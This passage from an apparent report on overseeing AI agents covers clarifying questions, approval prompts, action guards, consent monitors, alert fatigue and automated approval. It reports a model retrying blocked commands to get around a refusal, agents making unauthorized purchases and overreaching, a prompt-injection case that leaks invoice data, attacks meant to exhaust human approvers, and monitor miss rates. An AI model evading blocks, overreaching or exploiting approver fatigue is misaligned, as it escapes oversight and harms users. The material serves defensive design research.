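Suppose there is a 30% chance that the teacher's group includes nonresidents, which would add a $250 surcharge. Asking would save $75 on average, which is worth a few seconds of the teacher's time. A question can also be valuable because it helps the agent decide what to ask next. The agent can use the answer to "Do any of the children live out of state?" to decide whether to ask how many, even though that answer doesn't settle the price.

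An agent can make this calculation only for gaps it has noticed. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method for training agents to ask useful questions. The trained agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, the highest rate of any method compared, but did not ask about the rest. Those instructions were vague from the start, whereas the teacher's request looks complete until the agent reaches a page where the price depends on residency.

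How often an agent asks questions also depends on what developers tell it about the user. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.99 questions per trial when the missing information was critical and the user was described as a supervisor. The average fell to 0.22 when the missing information was minor and the user was described as a busy executive. Part of this drop is sensible because minor gaps deserve fewer questions. But an agent told not to disturb the user also makes more assumptions, so the busiest users may have the most assumptions to review afterwards.

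Atlas offers a compromise for unattended runs. The agent can pause at a choice that has real consequences and that a reasonable person might make differently. If the user doesn't answer within a short time, the agent continues with a default agreed in advance. When the user is asleep, that default works much like an ordinary assumption, so the display still needs to show which default the agent used.

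Showing choices afterwards works well when the user can still change the result. A researcher can run a deferred experiment the next day, and a data analyst can compare nine results before drawing a conclusion. Showing choices afterwards works badly for purchases, deletions and emails, because an agent can't buy the tickets in several ways and let the user pick one. In the teacher's case, the best time to show the choice was after the agent had found the price and before it bought anything. By then it had visited the ticket page, so it could have shown both the resident and nonresident totals and asked which applied.

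## Identifying and presenting consequential actions

The agent's software could have shown the teacher both ticket totals in time only if it had detected that the next click would buy something. Software that describes a whole run likewise has to pick out the consequential actions, those that are hard to undo, affect other people, or spend, disclose or delete something of value. It can then list them prominently or show an approval prompt, which pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses the action.

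### Rules based on the type of action

The easiest method is to use a fixed list of commands, as in the earlier rule that showed only deletions and emails. In the folder run, that rule treats the correct deletion at call 20 the same as the wrong one at call 26.

A fixed list also misses files lost through other commands. The standard command for renaming a file, `mv`, normally replaces any file that already has the new name, without warning. The folder run includes four renames, and the rule covers none of them. A script can also delete files without any deletion command appearing in the log.

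*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends considering five things before interrupting the user: whether the action is reversible, whether it reaches other people or outside systems, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, how much the action costs, and whether it is new in this context. At call 26, reversibility and reach would favor asking, but confidence and novelty would not, because the agent was confident that the file was a duplicate and had already deleted another file at call 20. A novelty rule would have given more scrutiny to that earlier deletion, which was correct.

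### Action guards in Magentic-UI

Rules based on commands work poorly in a browser, where the same click can open a menu or place an order. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an "action guard" that combines rules with a language model. The developer gives each type of action one of three labels:

| Label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user has to approve it |
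| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling | The agent goes ahead |

The labels save time on easy cases but leave most of the hard ones to the model. On the aquarium's website, choosing a date and clicking "Buy" are both clicks, so the model has to tell them apart. Even if it does, the user gets a yes-or-no question about the purchase. The prompt would reveal the mistaken assumption about residency only if it also listed the ticket type.

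Codex has a related safeguard called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks unsafe ones itself. But a blocked agent may try again. In OpenAI's tests of how models react to a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A guard therefore needs to recognize a reworded version of an action it has just blocked.

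### Classifying the effects of an action

Reversibility is a matter of degree. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) classifies the effects of actions in phone apps into 10 general categories and 35 specific ones, based on workshops with 12 experts. It describes five levels of reversibility. A user may be able to undo an action in one step, in several steps, only within a time limit, only at certain stages (such as before an order ships), or only with outside help.

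Some of the other categories are also useful for deciding what to display. Applied to the folder run, they separate two actions that a simple rule would flag in the same way:

| Question | Deleting `survey (1).csv` | Emailing the report |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo it? | Only with a backup | Perhaps, within a short time limit |
| Would undoing it remove every effect? | Yes, if the backup is complete | No, if someone has already read it |
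| Whom does it affect? | The colleague who added the responses | The recipient |
| When would the harm appear? | When someone needs the responses | As soon as the wrong person reads it |

Whether a deleted file can be recovered depends on how it was stored as well as on the command that deleted it. A law professor whose syllabus Claude deleted could recover it because Dropbox had kept a copy.

Zhang and colleagues then had 15 people record actions that they wouldn't want an agent to take unsupervised. Annotators rated 26.8% of the 209 usable recordings as minimal, meaning that an agent could go ahead without asking; 49.3% as moderate, meaning that they would want to confirm the action or see a summary first; and 23.9% as significant, meaning that they would want to do it themselves. Actions rated moderate or significant were much rarer in samples from two existing collections of phone tasks,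 making up only 7.8% and 1.9%.

The first two annotators agreed on the overall level 95.0% of the time, but on reversibility only 55.5%. The gap is large, although these are raw percentages and reversibility had more options to choose from. It may be better to build a guard around whether the user would want to be asked first than around whether the action can be undone.

The language models in the study did badly. The best, a version of GPT-4 that could read screenshots, matched the annotators' overall rating 58.4% of the time, while always answering "moderate" would have scored 49.3%. Current models would probably do much better, but it is still worth checking whether they overestimate an action's impact, since that causes needless interruptions. The models in the study often made this mistake. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as significant even though the history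 was empty.

### Importance scores from reinforcement learning

A program can also rank moments by how much is at stake. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many such agents estimate a Q-value for each available action, which is the total future reward they expect if they take that action and then continue as usual. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used these values to score the importance of a situation *s*:

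I(*s*) = max Q(*s*, *a*) − min Q(*s*, *a*)

Here the maximum and minimum are taken over the available actions *a*, so the score is the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. With invented values for the video game Pac-Man, two situations might score as follows:

| Situation | Up | Left | Right | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghosts nearby | 310 | 305 | 300 | 310 − 300 = 10 |
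| Ghost close by on the right | 290 | 280 | 20 | 290 − 20 = 270 |

The second situation gets a high score whichever way the player turns, so a narrow escape is as likely to appear in the summary as a fatal mistake. The program ran 50 games and kept the five highest-scoring moments, each in a clip of 40 consecutive game states. A second version compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, so that five nearly identical escapes don't fill it.

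Amir and Amir tested the first version of HIGHLIGHTS on 40 people, who watched summaries of two computer players, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned a bonus if they picked the better player. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 5.2 times as high with the version that avoids repetition as with random clips.

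Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with the basic HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see only a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

The study is good evidence for selecting moments by what is at stake, but its participants were judging a player's general skill. A user checking the folder run has to find one mistake, and the formula would suit that task poorly for two reasons.

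- **The worst option is nearly always terrible.** An agent with access to a terminal could delete the whole folder at any point, so all 40 calls would score high. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may not make sense when many actions are available. A developer would have to restrict the comparison to plausible alternatives.
- **The values come from the agent.** At call 26, an agent that takes the survey file for a duplicate might value deleting it at 10 and keeping it at 9, for an importance of 1. If it knew about the sixty extra responses, it might value deletion at −50 and keeping the file at 10, for an importance of 60. The score is low because the agent is unaware of the danger.

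A language-model agent also doesn't normally produce Q-values, so another model would have to estimate them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that scores of this kind tend to highlight extreme behavior. The scores therefore suit a list of warnings better than a summary of ordinary work.

### When OpenAI's agents ask for confirmation

OpenAI trains its computer-use agents to recognize consequential actions themselves. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent should ask the user before finalizing any action that affects the state of the world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive websites, such as a bank's, it also pauses if the user stops watching.

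The card reports recall, the share of relevant actions before which the agent asked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) give similar scores from a newer test:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Confirmations in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
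| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 100% | 98% | 94% |

OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many confirmations as missing. Even so, the agents seem to recognize payments more reliably than the wide range of other actions they should ask about. Recall also does not count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI stopped training a single confirmation policy into the model. Instead, the model follows written instructions that combine OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions with a policy that developers can change. A company could, for instance, require approval for any deletion in a shared folder. This would be sensible, because OpenAI's separate tests of destructive actions gave weaker results. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 out of 1 for avoiding accidental destruction, but only 0.57 for preserving the user's work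 in long tasks where it had to undo only its own changes.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured how often runs ended badly with and without the confirmation policy. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without → with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
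| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |
| Data disclosed without permission | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorized transactions but less than two-fifths of its data leaks, and it didn't reduce Astra's leaks. One likely reason is that a purchase usually ends with one recognizable click, while a leak can depend on what the agent put in a file much earlier.

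### Approving a range of actions

Asking about every consequential action can produce many prompts, and people pay less attention as prompts multiply. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, which lets users approve a bounded range of actions instead of a single call or every use of a tool. Later calls within that range run without another prompt. In a study with 16 people, this covered 41.9% of tool calls. Participants could also write a restriction in ordinary language, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone, and the software enforced it while the agent worked.

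An agent can safely reuse an approval only if the approval's scope includes the conditions that made the original action acceptable. A user who approves "send files to the auditor" has specified the tool and the recipient but not what the files may contain.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe how this can go wrong:

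1. A user gives an agent the job of reconciling supplier invoices and reporting to an outside auditor, who may receive "summary totals only".
2. The agent reads a supplier's note in which an attacker has planted instructions.
3. Following those instructions, the agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`.
4. The agent asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

A guard would rightly flag the last step, but the prompt wouldn't help the user much, because the user allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Flagging the third step wouldn't be much better, because copying rows into a local file discloses nothing, and the harm comes from the combination of steps.

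Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, by contrast, is visible in the call itself, as when the agent tries to send a file to someone the user has ruled out. Highlighting the recipient's name is enough to expose that violation, but it would not expose the one in the invoice case.

To detect cumulative violations, they built a monitor that records the lineage of each file. When the agent reads several files and then writes a new one, the monitor treats the new file as descended from all of them:

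lineage(new file) ⊇ lineage(file 1) ∪ … ∪ lineage(file *k*)

This is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. But lineage alone can't show whether an action breaks the user's restriction, because an acceptable file of totals also descends from the raw rows. The monitor therefore checks how the agent derived the file and compares the result with the restriction. It then labels the pending action "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

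### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues use the monitor's records in an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. For the invoice case, a simplified version would look like this:

```
Your instruction   Send the auditor summary totals only
Pending action     Send report.csv to the auditor
Combined effect    The auditor would receive a file
                   built from raw invoice rows
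Evidence           Events 3 and 4  [open]

                   [Approve]   [Deny]
```

The instruction appears in the user's own words, and the details of the pending action come from the monitor's record, so the agent can't misdescribe them. If the details change after the user approves, the software checks the action again. The screen leaves the user to decide whether the action is a violation. The evidence line works like the provenance links described earlier.

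In their study, 80 unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions about whether to approve an agent's proposed action, for 960 decisions in total. Half the proposals violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact arguments of the call.
- The chronological log added the user's original instructions and every earlier event in order of time.
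- The Ledger contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect.

| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Benign actions approved | Median time | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Detailed prompt | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
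| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, but the median decision took more than twice as long and people reported a much higher workload. The study can't show which information mattered most, because the log added the user's instructions and the agent's history together. A short prompt that only repeated "summary totals only" above the buttons might have achieved some of the same reduction with much less time and effort.

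The comparison between the log and the Ledger is the most useful for designers because the two differ only in how the facts are arranged. The rate of unsafe approvals was 8.3 points lower with the Ledger. After adjusting for differences between participants, scenarios and the order of trials, Hossain and colleagues estimated the difference at −7.9 points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8), so the Ledger may prevent a large share of unsafe approvals, prevent none, or cause a few more. The adjusted gain in comprehension, 5.1 points, is also uncertain (−4.1 to 14.8). The evidence is a little better for speed, with decisions 5.4 seconds faster (0.1 to 11.0).

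People using the Ledger also approved slightly fewer benign actions, with an adjusted difference of −1.7 points (−10.9 to 7.5). Their overall accuracy was higher, at 80.8% against 77.5%, but this depends on half the proposals being unsafe. On the raw figures, people using the log would make more correct decisions if fewer than one proposal in six were unsafe, as is likely in ordinary use. Even then, the Ledger could be the better choice, since wrongly sending out raw invoices usually does more harm than wrongly blocking an email.

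Hossain and colleagues also compared unsafe approvals in different kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Chronological log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Local violations | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violations | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Workflows with 12 steps | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violations that depend on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The last row is disappointing, because the Ledger's purpose is to connect distant steps. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too compressed when the data passes through several intermediate files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. The proportional improvement was also about as large for local violations, where there was little history to connect, so the clearer layout may have helped for more general reasons, such as placing the user's instruction close to the pending action. Both patterns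 are tentative, because each row has so few cases and some cases are counted in more than one row.

### How well the monitor detects violations

The volunteers always saw correct statements of the combined effect, but a real system depends on the monitor to produce them. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 120 violations and 120 matched benign actions. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms. Detection was lower for cumulative violations (86.2%) than for local ones (95.0%). The 240 cases were scripted variants of only 24 pairs of scenarios, so they were less varied than 240 independent cases would be.

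Removing parts of the monitor reduced its detection of cumulative violations, to 60.0% without the lineage links and to 20.0% without any memory of earlier steps. Without the user's restriction to compare against, detection fell to 37.5% and false alarms rose from 5 to 15. A general warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for the user's instruction. Detection also fell to 63.8% when the record of events was incomplete, which is likely with tools that don't report everything they change.

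The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. They tested this with two small open-weight models, which are far less capable than current commercial agents. Across 120 runs with planted instructions, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 benign tasks.

Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking clear violations automatically and sending only the "unknown" cases to the user, with a note of what evidence is missing. Users would then not have to make decisions that software can settle, but the approach relies on the user having stated a restriction. In the folder run, the user said only to tidy up, so the monitor would have found no violated instruction at call 26, whereas the simple rule that flags every deletion would have caught it.

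## Why frequent warnings stop working

A rule that flags every deletion would have paused the folder run at call 26, but by then the user would already have approved a nearly identical prompt at call 20. Someone who works with agents all day may answer hundreds of these prompts, most of them about harmless actions.

### Three reasons for ignoring a warning

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention that follows many warnings of little value. People may ignore a warning because they have habituated to it, meaning that their response has weakened through repetition alone. They may have learned that the warning is usually wrong, in which case ignoring it can be reasonable. Or they may not have time to read it. These causes call for different remedies, and different evidence would reveal each one:

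| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention falls with repetition even when the warnings stay equally reliable, and recovers after a break or a change in appearance |
| False alarms | Attention falls as the share of false warnings rises, but stays high for kinds of warning that are usually right |
| Lack of time | Attention improves when people have longer to decide, with the same warnings |

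All three causes appear in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there were too many requests to go through, and another objected that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Self-reports like these can't show how much each cause contributes, because people may not know why they stopped reading.

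Medical researchers have studied alert fatigue for much longer but seldom define it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found a working definition in only one. They recommend measuring alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. That would distinguish people who stopped responding well from people who never did, but it wouldn't distinguish habituation from learned distrust.

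### Why most flags are false

False alarms are hard to avoid when the thing a detector looks for is rare. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.32%) matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder with everything in it or overwriting the history of a shared project. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 actions, it would produce these flags:

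| | Actions | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 32 | 31 |
| Other | 9,968 | 498 |
| Total | 10,000 | 529 |

Only about 6% of the flags are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of irreversible actions, *r* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the share of other actions that it wrongly flags,

share of flags that are correct = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Catching every irreversible action would barely change the share of flags that are correct. Reducing the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 38%. At the original rates, a median session of 59 actions would produce about three flags, and a correct one would appear only once every five or six sessions.

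Even a correct flag may interrupt someone needlessly, because people often want the irreversible action. A developer who asks an agent to delete an old folder doesn't need a warning that the folder will be deleted. If users wanted nine out of ten of the irreversible actions, they would stop only about three of the 529 flagged actions.

The 0.32% is a rough figure. For example, the pattern for deleting a whole folder doesn't match a command that deletes a single file, like the one at call 26. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of actions by agents on its public programming interface are irreversible, including emails to customers. At that rate, 13% of the detector's flags would be correct, so few that people would still learn to click "Approve".

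### Drug alerts

Doctors face a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns them about allergies, doses and drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% interval 73.0 to 86.7). A meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%, even though changes to the software had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

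Many of these overrides are correct. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen medications whose alerts doctors often overrode. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode alerts most often. Of these overrides, 68.2% were judged appropriate, but the rest exposed patients to risks such as dangerously low blood pressure.

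The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the 23 studies reviewed by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, gives separate figures for several types of alert:

| Alert | Overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
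| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although they would have overridden allergy alerts far more often if they had been responding sensibly to false alarms. Yet they accepted most alerts about duplicate drugs. Ray and colleagues argue that similar override rates for all types would suggest fatigue, while a pattern like this one may mean that clinicians misjudge how relevant some alerts are. In that case, explaining the danger to the kidneys more clearly could work better than showing fewer alerts.

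The number of alerts may still matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. However, the shifts with the most alerts may also have been the busiest, so lack of time could explain these results.

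### Security warnings

The clearest evidence of habituation comes from computer security. Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply after the second exposure. In a later study, they combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week and found that attention to the warnings declined during the week but partly recovered between days. That recovery suggests habituation rather than distrust, because someone who had learned to distrust a warning would presumably still distrust it the next morning.

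A three-week field experiment tested warnings about the permissions that phone apps request. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

People don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers in 2013. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. They clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, but only 33% of Firefox's. Certificate warnings often result from a harmless mistake by the site's owner, so false alarms could explain why people ignore them more than malware warnings. The difference between browsers suggests that a warning's design matters too, although the two browsers had different users.

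### What approval rates for agents show

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August and interprets this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of prompts if 99% of them concerned harmless actions that the user wanted.

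According to the same article, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. So the product can get users to push back, at least when it asks about a whole approach. Part of the gap must come from what users are being asked about, though, since they can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

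Habituation could explain the decline, but testers may also have learned to distrust the prompts, since nearly every earlier one had been harmless, or become impatient to finish. Repetition within the session can't be the main problem, because even at the start testers missed about 83% of the commands. They may have brought habits from their own work, failed to understand the commands, or cared little about a test environment that held nothing of theirs.

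An independent experiment also suggests that the number of prompts isn't the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions by an agent. Seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action, and another saw only the actions a model escalated. A third group wrote a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

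| | Every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts about overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Cutting the number of prompts almost in half didn't make people more careful, and neither did making most of the prompts about overreach. The session was too short for much habituation, so this doesn't show that frequent prompts are harmless over months of use. The group with its own rules did worst, with an adjusted gap of 20.1 points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) from the group that saw every action. Some of its members joined in a later recruitment round that assigned everyone to it, so assignment wasn't fully random.

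Approval also wasn't always a mistake. For 31 people, their own rules led to a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight. All of them approved the call, and they may have been glad of it. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it. As with irreversible actions that users want, the number of "wrong" approvals depends on who decides what the user wanted.

### When users turn the prompts off

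Many users stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%. The company thinks users move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That's plausible, but an interruption can come too late to prevent a deletion, and a turn without an interruption doesn't show that anybody was watching.

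*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Even a user who read that prompt carefully couldn't make a good decision from it, so some of what looks like warning fatigue is a lack of information.

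Attackers may also try to exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear down the person approving actions, or to show them a harmless-looking summary. An attacker could trigger many trivial approval requests before a harmful one, so that a tired user approves it without checking.

### Comparing remedies

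| Remedy | How it works | What the user no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Severity tiers | Interrupts only for the most serious warnings | Minor warnings, which people soon ignore |
| Grouped requests | Asks once for several actions | Each action in the group |
| Changing appearance | Counters habituation | Nothing, but every warning takes more attention |
| Sandboxing | Limits the damage, so fewer actions need approval | Actions inside the sandbox |
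| Automated approval | Has software decide on most actions | Every action the software allows |

In the hospital system studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, 96.9% of mandatory alerts stopped the prescription, compared with 54.2% of warnings and 1.0% of reminders. The three levels covered different problems, so these figures don't show what moving an alert up a level would achieve. But doctors disregarded nearly all of the 52,146 reminders, so the reminders had little effect. For an AI agent, a line in the record of the run would probably serve as well as a reminder.

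The top tier also has to stay small. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they already check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. If a display put every file edit in the top tier, users would use up that extra care on routine work.

Grouping requests, as with the bounded approvals in *Options, Not Clicks*, reduces repetition without removing the user from the decision. Approving a plan is a coarser kind of grouping, and people seem to take it more seriously, judging by the 39% rejection rate. But approving a step such as "Remove duplicates" would have let call 26 through without the user seeing it. People may also decline to decide on a whole group in advance. In Yan's study, 114 of the 140 standing rules were "ask", and most of the overreach that occurred went ahead because users approved it when prompted. Counting the time spent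 writing the rules, users did not reliably save time compared with answering every prompt.

Of these remedies, only changing a warning's appearance has direct evidence that it reduces habituation, from the brain scans and the field experiment with phone apps. Neither involved an agent's approval prompts. Changing the appearance also doesn't reduce false alarms. If 498 of 529 flags are wrong, making each one look new draws more attention to the 498, and people may soon learn that the new designs are no more reliable than the old one. The remedy makes more sense for a small set of warnings that are usually right.

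A sandbox is an environment where the agent can work freely but can't reach anything outside. It avoids the base-rate problem because nobody has to predict which action will do damage. In the folder run, the agent could have worked on a copy of the shared folder, and the original survey file would have survived until the user accepted the changes. But the user would then have to review all the changes at once, and might still miss the deletion.

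Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic points out that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The email at call 40 would need an exception because it takes effect outside the sandbox. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to requests when they worked in a controlled environment, which is sensible only if the requested action can't affect anything outside that environment.

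Automated approval removes the most prompts. Claude Code calls this auto mode and has used it by default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 14, 2026. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check. A fast filter screens most other actions, and a slower check with written reasoning reconsiders anything the filter would block. The model running these checks sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach, and the user gets a prompt after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

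Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| | Fast filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorized actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With the 0.32% base rate from earlier, the two stages together would block about 67 of 10,000 actions, and 40% of those blocks would be correct. That is much better than 6%, but the two stages also miss more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite a project's history.

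In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%. It caught 800 commands that a person had approved, while people caught only six that it had allowed. However, the commands were obvious, which made the test easy for software, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, the evidence favors automated approval over the way most people answer prompts. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends human review.

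Users also lose some control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents with 21 research proposals and found that the commercial products often make people choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they can barely inspect or adjust. Auto mode does let users add their own rules, such as actions it must never allow. But when it wrongly allows an action, the user has no chance to refuse and can discover the mistake only from its effects or the record of the run.

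## How people read agent records in everyday use

If an automated check wrongly allows an action, someone can still find it in the record of the run, but only by reading the right part. In interviews and observation, people mostly checked whatever was quickest to check, even when they said they wanted more detail.

### Rules of thumb among developers

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 were mostly veterans, and 13 of them had programmed for at least seven years. When they reviewed an agent's finished work, they relied on four rules of thumb:

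| Rule of thumb | What the developer looks at | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The plan describes what the agent did | The plan | Agents often abandon planned steps |
| Passing tests mean the code is correct | Test results | The tests may not cover the fault |
| A quick look reveals problems | Function names, summaries of changes, the agent's reasons | The error may look like ordinary work |
| It is reasonable to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | Sometimes whether a second agent agrees | Both agents may make the same mistake |

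None of these checks would have caught the wrong deletion in the folder run. The agent followed its plan, there were no tests to run, and the deletion looked routine. One developer checked that the agent's actions matched its stated reasons, but they also matched in the folder run.

Some developers were stricter, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's knowledge of the code. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Repeating a thorough review also took a lot of work, because asking the agent to fix one problem could change code elsewhere, and the developer then had to read everything again. For large changes, one developer had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the code, then used it to check that the main parts were in place.

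Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but the interviews can't show how many errors people miss because of them.

### Attention during a task

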